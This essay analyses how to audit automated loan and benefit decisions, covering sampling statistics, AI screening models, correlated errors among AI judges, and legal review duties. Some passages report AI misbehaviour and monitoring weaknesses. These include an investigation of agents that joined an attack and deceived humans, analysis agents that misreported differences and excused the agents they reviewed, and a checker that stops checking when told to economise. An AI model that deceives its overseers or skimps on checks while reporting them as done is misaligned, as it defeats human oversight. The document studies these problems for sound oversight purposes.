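Reviewers' errors do more damage in an audit of loan decisions than in an audit of ballots. Auditors can settle a disagreement about a ballot by looking at it again, but a loan file doesn't show what the right decision was. The hasty reviewers described earlier catch 40% of wrong decisions and overturn 4% of right ones. If 5% of decisions are wrong, they flag 2% of all decisions correctly and 3.8% by mistake, so only about a third of the decisions they flag are actually wrong.

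The 5.8% is close to the true 5% only because the false alarms happen to roughly offset the errors that the reviewers miss. If the lender improved its model until 1% of decisions were wrong, the same reviewers would still flag 4.4%. If the model got worse and 10% were wrong, they would flag 7.6%, which is less than twice as many even though the error rate is ten times as high.

An auditor who knows the catch rate *c* and false correction rate *f* can undo this:

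true error rate = (share flagged − f) ÷ (c − f)

Here that gives (5.8 − 4) ÷ (40 − 4), or 5%. Dividing by 0.36 magnifies the random variation, so checking 1,825 files now gives the rate only to within about three points. Narrowing that to one point would take about 16,200 files and €130,000, even if the lender knew both rates exactly, which it won't.

Checking fewer files properly would be better. For about €117,000, the lender could have two people examine each of the 1,825 files separately, each spending an hour on it, with a phone call to the applicant. A third person could settle disagreements. An hour per file is unaffordable for a million applications but reasonable for a sample.

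Even careful reviewers can't check whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the audit measures only how often the model's decisions differ from theirs. If the reviewers share the model's bias against some kind of applicant, the audit won't detect it.

Errors concentrated in a small group are also easy to miss. Suppose the invented lender's model wrongly decides 30% of applications from people who have recently moved from abroad, and these people make up 1% of applicants. They suffer 3,000 wrong decisions a year, but a sample of 1,825 would include about 18 of their files, with five or six errors among them. The auditor would notice the problem only by looking at that group separately. Checking many groups, however, produces false alarms. Among 20 groups with identical error rates, on average one will fall outside its 95% margin by chance, so the auditor should take a new sample from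 a suspicious group before drawing conclusions. McBurnett warns of a similar mistake in elections, which is to assume that auditing one contest limits the risk in the others.

A sample's error rate also applies only to the model that made the sampled decisions. Medicare's rate for the 2025 fiscal year covers claims from July 2023 to June 2024. With a similar delay, a lender that had since replaced its model would get a rate for one it no longer used. If the invented lender retrained its model every month and wanted each version's rate to within one percentage point, it would pay to have 1,825 files checked each month, or about €175,000 a year.

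The lender can't save this money by counting appeals instead, even though it has to review them anyway, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Say that 25,000 of the invented lender's 300,000 refusals are wrong, as before, and that 3,000 of its 15,000 appeals concern a wrong refusal. A critic could divide the 3,000 justified appeals by all appeals and conclude that 20% of refusals are wrong, while the lender could divide them by all refusals and conclude that 1% are. The true figure is 8.3%, and neither calculation covers wrong approvals. Appeals are much better for discovering what kinds of errors exist. One complaint from the woman with the renamed street could lead the lender to the other nine applicants, whom a random sample would probably miss.

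### The files outside the sample

If the invented lender checks 1,825 files perfectly, it will find about 91 wrong decisions. It can reverse those, but the other 49,900 or so people whose applications it decided wrongly that year will not be told. Each applicant has about a 1 in 550 chance of being in the sample.

Elections avoid this problem because all the voters share one result. If a sample casts enough doubt on the count, auditors can count every ballot by hand, and correcting the winner fixes the result for everyone. Refusals have to be corrected one at a time. Medicare's contractors repay or recover money on the sampled claims they find to be wrong, but the $28.83 billion is a projection and doesn't identify the other wrong claims.

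Besides leading to a better model, sampling can help some past applicants when an error follows a pattern that the lender can search for, such as an address that changed on the day a town renamed its streets. An applicant whose file contains an isolated mistake still needs a way to request a review of her case, even if the model is right 99% of the time in the sample.

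## How much of the checking can be left to other machines?

A random sample leaves almost every applicant's file unread, but software can read them all. The lender's model decides as before. A second model then reads each file and the decision, and flags anything that looks wrong, such as an address date that contradicts an electricity bill. People examine the flagged files. They also examine a random sample of the rest, because otherwise nobody would know what the second model missed.

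*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) describes such a system for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. After a caseworker makes a preliminary decision, a language model would read the documents in the file and flag specific errors for staff to check. This should make each check shorter than with ordinary risk scoring, which picks out files likely to contain an error and leaves staff to search for it. But the researchers simulated the flags by taking errors already on record, dropping some at random and adding false ones. Their results show what flags of a given accuracy would be worth, and a real model's flags could be much worse.

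### The invented lender's bill

Suppose the second model flags 10% of the invented lender's decisions, or 100,000 files. These include 35,000 of the 50,000 wrong decisions and 65,000 right ones. The overall catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that the model flags multiplied by the share of those that reviewers correct. If reviewers correct 40% of the errors in the files they check, as before, the lender catches 70% × 40%, or 28%, of its wrong decisions.

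Checking by machine costs little. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) puts the running cost of an AI check at 4.4 cents per clinical note, and at that rate a million loan files would cost about €40,000. Having two people each spend an hour on each of 1,825 files that the machine passed would add about €117,000. The table includes both costs in its last two rows and assumes that reviewers overturn 1% of the correct decisions they see.

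| What people read | Cost | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every file, 15 minutes each | €8 million | 20,000 | 9,500 | 39,500 |
| Flagged files, 15 minutes each | €0.96 million | 14,000 | 650 | 36,650 |
| Flagged files, an hour each with a phone call, catching 80% | €3.4 million | 28,000 | 650 | 22,650 |

Screening works better here than reading every file. It corrects fewer errors at 15 minutes a file, but reviewers can't make correct decisions wrong in files they don't read. The lender can also spend some of the savings on phone calls.

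Reviewers may overturn more than 1% of the right decisions that the machine flags, since they would take a flag as a sign that something is probably wrong. If they overturned 10%, they would turn 6,500 right decisions into wrong ones, and the cheaper screening arrangement would leave 42,500 wrong decisions, more than if reviewers read every file. The assumption that the machine flags 70% of the errors is also doubtful.

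### How well machines check

Machine checkers do best when the question is narrow and the answer is in the material they are given. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared five AI graders with human labels on about 5,000 verdicts. The graders matched teaching assistants 76–81% of the time on whether a student's chemistry answer met a checklist item. The most expensive grader cost less than half a cent per verdict. On essays by language learners, three of the graders chose the same level as the human raters only 14–30% of the time, while the raters matched one another 51% of the time.

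AI judges have more trouble noticing missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that they detected only 18.3% of omissions in a test on 131 pairs of clinical notes. If the hypothetical lender's second model flagged only 18.3% of wrong decisions, reviewers spending 15 minutes on each flagged file would correct about 3,700 errors instead of 14,000.

How thoroughly a model checks also depends on its instructions. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review AI-written drafts with planted errors. It caught 32% of the errors when allowed one record lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When it could choose how much to check, it nearly always checked nothing or everything, and it switched at roughly the point where the costs in its prompt made checking worthwhile. A lender that told its screening model to be economical might therefore get no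 screening. Machine review doesn't always save money either. In a comparison on 20 cases, having a cheaper model write drafts and then reviewing them cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write them, and no errors got through either way.

Machines do much worse when the checking requires expert judgment of merit. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model tested, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would pick it 77% of the time. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6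 Sol did little better than guessing.

With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong worked out that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Still, if a model does barely better than chance on cases where experts agree, it shouldn't decide which cases the experts see.

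Finding faults is easier than ranking proposals. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on two papers that AI agents wrote and expert reviewers rejected. The agents' own AI reviews had already raised many of the experts' objections. A screening model needs to be able to find faults, since its flags only have to direct a person to the right page.

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

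People spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs of those two agent runs. The investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had several hundred times as many runs to examine. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. Two METR staff and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, reading them all once at 250 words a minute would take 130,000 hours, or 81 years of full-time work.

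People chose the questions but left most of the reading to machines. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol went through all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or deceiving humans. They listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the top-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote reports. The three investigators read many of the messages themselves, but only selected parts of the transcripts, usually parts the agents had picked out. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 a transcript.

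The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of what some of the searches found. The investigators also caught some errors late. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which made its summaries too charitable. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

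On their second visit, the investigators found the biggest gap in the transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random and having agents search for each message's author. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the agents could trace only three of those, which meant that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. When the investigators repeated the test, the agents found the exact origin of 93 of the 100 messages and the probable author of six more.

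METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had misled it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same model produced and checked part of the material.

### The same mistakes twice

A second check is most useful when it catches errors the first one missed. Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, which statisticians call correlated error. Rao and Callison-Burch took the most confident mistakes of one cheap grader and gave the same cases to larger language models, which repeated the mistake 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Passing uncertain cases from the cheap grader to a more expensive one saved money, but it beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 percentage points.

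A formula from survey statistics converts correlation into a number of independent checkers. If *n* checkers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, together they provide about as much evidence as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which means the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. For three of the strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the correlation was 0.56, so the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared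 with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that even 32 judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes on a similar measure.

Buying the checker from another company may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but also that accurate models share more errors than weak ones. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between strong models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's own models (0.40). Their experiment doesn't show why.

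Correlated misses could badly mislead the invented lender. Suppose it adds a third model that, like the second, misses 30% of wrong decisions. If the two models' misses were unrelated, both would miss 9% of the errors, or 4,500 decisions. If the third model repeats 80% of the second one's misses, both miss 24%, or 12,000. The lender sees only the errors that at least one of them flagged. The two models agree on 54% of those when their misses are unrelated, and on 84% when they are correlated. A lender reassured by agreement would therefore be more confident in the correlated case, where the models together miss more errors.

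Checking a sample by hand would reveal the difference. If the two models together passed about 850,000 files, a careful check of 1,825 of them would find around 26 wrong decisions, compared with about ten if the models' misses were unrelated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls human-labelled cases essential, because researchers need them to correct for the AI judge's bias. The people checking the sample also need information the machines lacked, for example from a phone call to the applicant. Otherwise they will accept the mistaken address just as the models did.

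### The hand work that remains

Better software can reduce the number of flagged files that people have to read, but people still need to check a sample of the files it passes. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), people checked 350 LinkedIn records that an AI model had labelled and found 62 cases that the model had missed and eight that it had flagged wrongly. Checking only the flagged records would have revealed the eight mistakes but none of the 62 missed cases.

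Checking the invented lender's sample takes 3,650 hours, about 1.5% of the 250,000 hours needed to spend 15 minutes on every file. A small lender would save much less, as it would with any sample. Repeating the careful checks every month to keep up with changes to either model would cost the invented lender about €1.4 million a year.

Lenders have a reason to skip the sample, because a screening model that misses more errors flags fewer files and so lowers the bill. *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025) tested an arrangement in which a bad model raises the bill instead. It used AI on spine images from clinical trials, which two people normally read separately. One person still read every image, but a second did so only if the AI disagreed with the first, which happened in about 60% of cases. When the researchers replaced the AI with random numbers, the cost rose to that of using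 people alone. But this arrangement needs one person to read every case, which would cost the invented lender €8 million.

### Would this count as human review?

Machine screening with a hand-checked sample could satisfy the AI Act for lending, since the Act sets no number of files for people to read. It could not satisfy California's SB 1120 for denials of care, because a second program that approves a denial isn't a clinician. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a refusal that two models agree on and nobody reads still seems to rest solely on automated processing, so the applicant would keep her right to human intervention. If an officer properly examines the flagged file, and not just the flag, the decision might count as human.

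A legislator could instead set a limit on errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents rules that send as few decisions as possible to a person while keeping the share of decisions that are both wrong and unaudited below a chosen level. For the invented lender, that share would be 1.5%, because its screening model passed 15,000 wrong decisions. But this measure counts every audited decision as corrected, and with 15-minute reviews about 3.7% of the lender's decisions would still be wrong. A legal limit should therefore count the errors left after review, and measuring those requires a second, more careful check of some flagged files too.

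*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) would let AI ratings replace human ones only where the task is well defined and mistakes do limited harm. Checking a date against a bill fits that description better than judging whether someone's hardship deserves an exception.

For a regulator to verify any of this, the lender would need to record the versions of both models for every decision, and whether and why the second model raised a flag. For each file a person examined, the record should show what they read, how long they took and what they changed. The lender would also need to log how it drew the random sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes auditing whether researchers understand AI-produced work, recommends choosing some audits at random even where risk signals guide the rest, so that auditors can track trends. An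 outsider should draw the lender's sample, or be able to repeat the draw, because a lender that picks its own files can leave out the embarrassing ones. The reviewers should not know which files the machine flagged.

A refused applicant should also be told if only software checked her file, because her right to a human review may depend on it.

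## What form of legal duty would be workable?

A legislator who wants people to be able to challenge a model's decisions can choose from at least eight duties and combine most of them. The table shows whom each duty protects, what it would cost the invented lender with its million applications a year, how a reluctant lender could evade it, and what a regulator could verify.

| Duty | Who it protects | Yearly cost to the invented lender | Easiest evasion | What a regulator can verify |
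|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every decision | Everyone, if the reviewers are good | €8 million at 15 minutes a file | Approve files unread | Time per file; accuracy only with planted errors or a second check |
| Review on request | People who know they can ask | €120,000 at 15 minutes, €480,000 at an hour | Hide the request form, or confirm refusals unread | Number of requests, time spent, results |
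| Audit by sample | Future applicants, and the few people sampled | €117,000 for 1,825 careful checks | Pick easy files, lose bad ones | Nearly everything, if an outsider draws the sample |
| Duty to explain | People who can spot a false reason | Little per letter once the software exists | Give the most convenient true reason | Whether rerunning the model gives the stated result |
| Preference for interpretable models | Everyone the model judges | No reviewers, but perhaps more wrong decisions | Search badly and report that no simple model is as good | Accuracy of the models the lender built, not of those it never tried |
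| System audit | Groups of applicants | A fixed sum per model | Claim that the law doesn't cover the tool | Results, if the regulator knows the tool exists |
| Public justification before launch | Everyone the system will affect | Staff time and delay | Test on favourable data, then change the model | Whether the evidence supports the system as launched |
| Liability for harm, with no audit duty | People who can prove harm | Compensation and lawyers | Keep few records | Only what comes out in court |

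For lending, three duties together would probably give the best value. An outsider draws 1,825 random files a year for careful checking. Anyone refused can see what the model used and have it rerun with corrected entries. Anyone still unhappy can ask an officer to look at new evidence. If 15,000 people ask and each review takes an hour, including a phone call, the lender pays €480,000 for the reviews and €117,000 for the sample. That is about 60 cents per application, compared with €8 for a 15-minute review of every file.

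The woman whose street was renamed would get her loan under this arrangement if she asked for a review, but thousands of wrongly refused people wouldn't ask. Reviewing every refusal to catch those cases would cost €2.4 million.

### Adding a person to cure a machine

There are reasons beyond error rates not to rely on reviewers alone. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe the MABA-MABA trap, named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Paul Fitts drew up an early one for air traffic control in 1951. A lawmaker falls into the trap by putting a flexible person beside a fast, consistent machine and expecting to get all these strengths at once. But the person and the machine form a new system, which can fail in ways that neither would alone.

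Their clearest example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core, which then partly melted. They did this because an instrument showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. Blaming the staff would have left the faulty display in place. After two 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators found a flaw in the automatic flight control, which the pilots' training had barely covered.

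Many American states make doctors consult an algorithm that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Researchers worry that it flags cancer patients as people who shop around for drugs. The company that sells it says it doesn't replace the doctor's diagnosis, but doctors who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk prosecution, so few have much reason to overrule it. Giving doctors the authority to overrule the score does little good if they can be prosecuted for doing so.

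Crootof and her colleagues want lawmakers to state why a person should be involved in a machine's decision, though they take no position on whether machines or people should decide. A person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while one who is there to give reasons must understand the decision but doesn't need the power to change it. If the real purpose is to have somebody to blame, an employee with no power over the decision is enough, but lawmakers should at least have to say that this is the purpose.

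They also recommend regulating the person and the machine together, as American railway rules do. Designers of automatic train controls must allow for the operator's limited memory and attention, keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, and give feedback on what the system did and why. Companies must record their assumptions about human performance so that somebody can check them later.

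That last requirement would suit lending. A lender that relied on reviewers would have to state the share of errors they catch, say 60%, and the regulator could test that figure by planting errors. The rest of the railway rules would probably be excessive for loans. Crootof and her colleagues concede that such heavy regulation comes from industries where failures kill people.

Critics faulted the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act because developers had to design systems for human oversight while deployers only had to follow the instructions, which left nobody responsible for oversight as a whole. The final Act gives deployers their own duties, but it still sets no limit on how many files a reviewer handles in a day.

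### A right to a person or to a good machine

If adding a person can make decisions worse, people may be better served by a right to a good machine. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) argues for this in the case of government decisions. He examines four grounds for a right to have a person decide: that people are more accurate overall, that individuals should be able to take part and hear reasons, that machines don't consider each case on its merits, and that machine decisions cause wider harm to society. He concludes that none justifies a general right.

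Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Statisticians call a risk score calibrated if its predictions match actual rates, so that, for example, about 10% of the people it rates as having a 10% risk of default do default. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality. He would not use machines where nothing measurable tracks what the decision is about, or where the decision calls for moral judgment.

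Huq mentions that Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure, went back to human judgment, and found defective pipes far less often.

Individual appeals can have a similar effect. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines an appeal system for school grades in which most complaints come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. If officials give in, the appeals increase the number of wrong grades.

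This could happen to the invented lender. If wrong refusals are as common among its 15,000 review requests as among all its refusals, 1,250 of the requests are justified. Hasty reviewers who catch 40% of errors and overturn 4% of right decisions would correct 500 wrong refusals but reverse 550 right ones. Careful reviewers who catch 80% and overturn 1% would correct 1,000 and reverse about 138. So a right to review is worth having only if the law also sets a standard for the review.

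The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* is sympathetic to Huq's view and suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI. Crootof and her colleagues cite a scholar who would already forbid people to intervene in some settings where they would add error and bias.

The best objection to Huq comes from a case he retells himself. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake, an error found by an official who looked into it. A well-calibrated tool can still make this mistake, because a handful of wrong flags barely affects its averages. Under Huq's approach, Taylor would have had to show that the tool was bad in general, when she only needed to show that it was wrong about her.

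The argument from contestability is that people should be able to dispute the facts behind a decision, because they often know things about themselves that nobody else has recorded. The argument holds even if officials judge worse than machines on average. But it supports a narrower right than the right to a human decision. If the town's records confirm that a street changed its name, software can correct the address and rerun the model. A person is needed when the evidence is unclear, or when someone wants to dispute the rule itself.

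Solove and Matsumi (2024) write that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms can't yet weigh and perhaps never will, and that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted. But they add that people often review a machine's output badly. This argument from dignity therefore supports having a person make certain decisions from the start, and gives little support to adding a reviewer at the end.

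Crootof and her colleagues suggest that a judge might keep a central role in sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better, because of what it means to be judged by a person. That reason does not apply to an air defence system intercepting a missile. Being refused a €10,000 loan matters to the applicant's life, but comparing her file with a lending standard takes little moral judgment. Deciding whether her illness excuses two missed payments takes more, so she has a stronger claim to have a person make that decision. Huq's own exception for morally charged decisions supports much the same conclusion.

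### What a regulator should ask to see

Suppose a regulator suspects that a lender's model treats minorities unfairly or takes too much risk, but can't follow the whole model. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this as a game between a regulator and a lender with different aims. The regulator sees only a short description of the model, namely the formula with a few inputs that best imitates its scores. She can fix the weights in that formula beforehand. The lender then builds the most accurate model that fits the description, and its score has two parts:

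score = (regulator's weights × described inputs) + (the rest of the lender's preferred model)

The regulator controls only the first part. She could gain complete control by allowing only models as simple as the description, but the lender would then lose the information in the other inputs and lend less accurately.

In one example, the model knows whether an applicant has defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. The credit line is a good sign when the economy is healthy and a bad one in a downturn. The lender cares about the average and the regulator about the downturn, so they disagree about the credit line but not about past defaults. If the description covers only past defaults, the lender can go on treating the credit line as a good sign. If it covers the credit line, the disagreement goes away, and the lender can use past defaults however it likes.

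Most explanation software would describe the wrong input here, because it is designed to capture as much of the model's behaviour as possible. If half of applicants have defaulted before, 30% have such a credit line, and each fact moves the score by 10 points, past defaults account for 10² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 units of variance in the scores and credit lines for 10² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21. An explanation limited to one input would therefore include past defaults, the input nobody disputes.

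Blattner and colleagues prove when it is better to allow a complex model and check its description than to insist on a simple one. It depends on which of two things a short formula describes with less error:

- the *difference* between the lender's ideal score and the regulator's
- the regulator's ideal score itself

A complex model is the better choice if the disagreement between the two sides is easier to describe than how to predict default. That will often be so, because predicting default takes many inputs while the disagreement may concern only a few. A simple model is better if the two sides disagree strongly and in complicated ways, or if it predicts nearly as well as the complex one.

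Simple models can even cause disagreement. A hospital and the vendor of its screening software may agree about what makes people ill but have different patients in mind. A flexible model can be accurate for both groups, but a model with one input has to trade accuracy for one group against accuracy for the other, and the vendor will choose the trade-off that suits the patients it has in mind.

The researchers then tried this on about 300,000 American credit files with 518 inputs, from people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. Using a complex model with no restrictions, it approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. A linear formula with five inputs cut the gap to 1.8 points but raised the squared prediction error by 18%. When the regulator instead controlled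 a five-input description of the complex model's average behaviour, the gap fell to 0.9 points and the error rose by 10%. When the five inputs were those that best predicted minority status, the gap fell to 0.04 points and the error again rose by about 10%.

This is good evidence for letting the regulator choose what a lender must explain, but the gap closed only at that approval threshold. The average predicted chance of repayment still differed by 4 percentage points between the groups, down from 10, so a lender with a different threshold might still approve them at different rates. The researchers also had to infer minority status from names and addresses, and a regulator would need that information too.

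Targeting helped much less in a second test, which assumed that people whose card applications had been rejected would all default in a downturn. A targeted description cut the model's error in the downturn by 12.5%, and a general one cut it by 12%. Blattner and colleagues describe complex models with explanations as better for both lender and regulator than simple ones. In this test, that is true when the regulator chooses the simple model. But by the lender's own measure, which gives the downturn a weight of 20%, a five-input formula the lender chose itself would have done slightly better than the complex model with either kind of description.

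These descriptions would not help the woman with the renamed street, because they cover the whole model and not her file, but they make system audits more precise. A regulator checking for discrimination should choose the inputs herself and compute the description from the lender's actual scores. This would also keep the lenders described earlier from picking whichever true explanation looks best.

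### Banning models that nobody can read

These results count against Rudin's rule less than they might seem to. A ban on all complex models would reduce the lender's accuracy, but her rule bars black boxes from some high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable model does as well. The five-input formula is also a weaker alternative to a black box than the carefully built models that Rudin had in mind.

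Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes that an interpretable model can match is hard to enforce because somebody has to look for one. A lender that would rather keep its neural network can spend a week on a poor points table and report that it performed worse. The regulator can check that table's accuracy but can't easily know what a better team would have built. Rudin also suggested a weaker duty, under which an organisation using a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A regulator could strengthen this duty by giving independent teams access to the data, with privacy protections, and banning the lender's model if one of them builds an interpretable model that is as accurate.

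The rule also needs a tolerance, since two models rarely perform exactly alike. Suppose the invented lender's best points table gets 5.5% of decisions wrong instead of 5%, so that switching to it would cause 5,000 more wrong decisions a year. The switch would offset those errors if it let a fifth of the 25,000 wrongly refused applicants spot a mistake and have it corrected. But many wrong refusals don't come from a false entry, and some applicants could have found a false entry by rerunning the complex model. For ordinary loans, half a percentage point is probably too much accuracy to give up. A court that uses a score to decide how long to imprison someone has more reason to accept the loss, because the defendant needs to be able to challenge the weights as well as the entries.

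### When explaining everything drives lenders away

A duty to explain can be too broad as well as too vague. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, build a model of two competing firms in which requiring full explanations can leave everybody worse off, customers included. Each firm chooses its quality and price, and the regulator sets how much of each decision a firm must explain. A customer's benefit from a firm, apart from a constant, is:

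θ × q − p − t × (1 − ξ) × d

Here *q* is the firm's quality, *p* is its price, and θ is how much this customer cares about quality. ξ is the share of the decision that the firm explains, from 0 to 1. The distance *d* measures how badly the firm's way of explaining suits the customer, and *t* is how much customers mind a bad fit.

If both firms explain everything, ξ is 1 and the last term is zero. Customers no longer have a reason to prefer one firm's explanations, so the firms compete on price until they can't cover their costs. In an invented market where *t* is €100 and each firm spends €5 per customer in the market on quality, both firms charge €100 × (1 − ξ) and serve half the customers, by the model's formulas. When they explain half of each decision, they charge €50, and each makes €20 per customer in the market after paying for quality. At 90% they charge €10 and break even. At 100%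 they charge nothing, lose money and leave, so customers have nobody to buy from.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that there are only two firms, every customer buys from one of them, explanations cost nothing to produce and don't reduce accuracy, and nobody uses them to copy or game a firm's model. It also assumes that the firms differ most when they explain least, which is odd if the difference lies in their explanations. Most importantly for lending, it assumes that every customer gets the product, so it leaves out the benefit of an explanation that helps somebody overturn a wrong refusal.

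Even on these assumptions, mandatory explanation usually raises total welfare or leaves it unchanged. The harm comes from requiring full explanations, and the regulator can avoid it by requiring less. The version published in a marketing journal in 2025, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, judges policies by what consumers gain and finds that flexible rules do better than both full transparency and no regulation. This is a reason not to make lenders explain every part of every decision to every customer, but it gives little reason not to tell refused applicants which entries counted against them and what would have changed the result.

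### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a system audit. Employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The main test is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool picks 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

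Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the institute Data & Society had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found audit reports for only 18 and notices to candidates for only 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool falls under it. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one factor among several can say it has nothing to audit. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, perhaps because employers with worse results didn't publish them.

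The city's enforcement did little to fix this. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city agency responsible. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency's own review had found one possible violation, while the comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17. According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

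According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency did little to look for violations itself. Complaints were unlikely to reveal much, since rejected candidates who don't know that software screened their applications wouldn't know to complain. The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

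New York's experience shows how badly a system audit requirement can work when the regulated company decides whether it applies. It is weaker evidence of whether audits find bias. A better law would make every employer or lender above a certain size declare which models influence its decisions, or sign a statement that none do, because a false statement is much easier to punish than a missing web page. The law should also cover any model that affects the result, as Colorado's does, so that companies can't escape it by calling a score one factor among several.

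Small firms need another arrangement, because a lender with 1,000 applications saves little by sampling. Several small lenders that use the same developer's model could pool their files and pay for one audit. Each would still have to check its own threshold and data, which the developer doesn't control.

### Justifying first or paying later

An audit of a running system comes after its mistakes have harmed the first people. For governments, Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that its reviewers improve decisions. The public would then have to approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

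Robodebt shows how much such a duty could save. Australian officials would have had to justify averaging people's incomes by testing the method on some real payslips before anyone received a demand for money. A determined government could still have pushed the scheme through, since a legislature can approve a bad justification, but it would have had to do so in public.

Prior approval works less well for private lenders. A bank may retrain its model every month, and no public body could debate each version. A regulator could instead approve the testing procedure, including the outside sample and the error rate at which the lender must stop using the model, and let the lender change the model as long as it follows that procedure. The duty makes most sense for systems that take money or liberty from people who can't go elsewhere.

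The opposite approach, which appeals to people who distrust regulators, is liability with no audit duty. Lenders would check as much or as little as they liked and pay for the harm they caused. This works only if enough wronged people claim. The lender in the earlier example would have spent €600 to rescue a loan worth €300 to it, so it needs another €300 of incentive. Damages of €1,200 provide that only if at least one in four wrongly refused applicants claims and wins. Hardly any of them would sue over that sum, and most wouldn't know they had a case.

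Blattner and colleagues also argue that when outcomes depend partly on luck, a regulator who punishes only bad results can't tell whether they came from the model or from chance. Firms that dislike risk also become too cautious. For example, a lender fined for every default would refuse more people. The paper suggests combining fines with checks on the model before launch.

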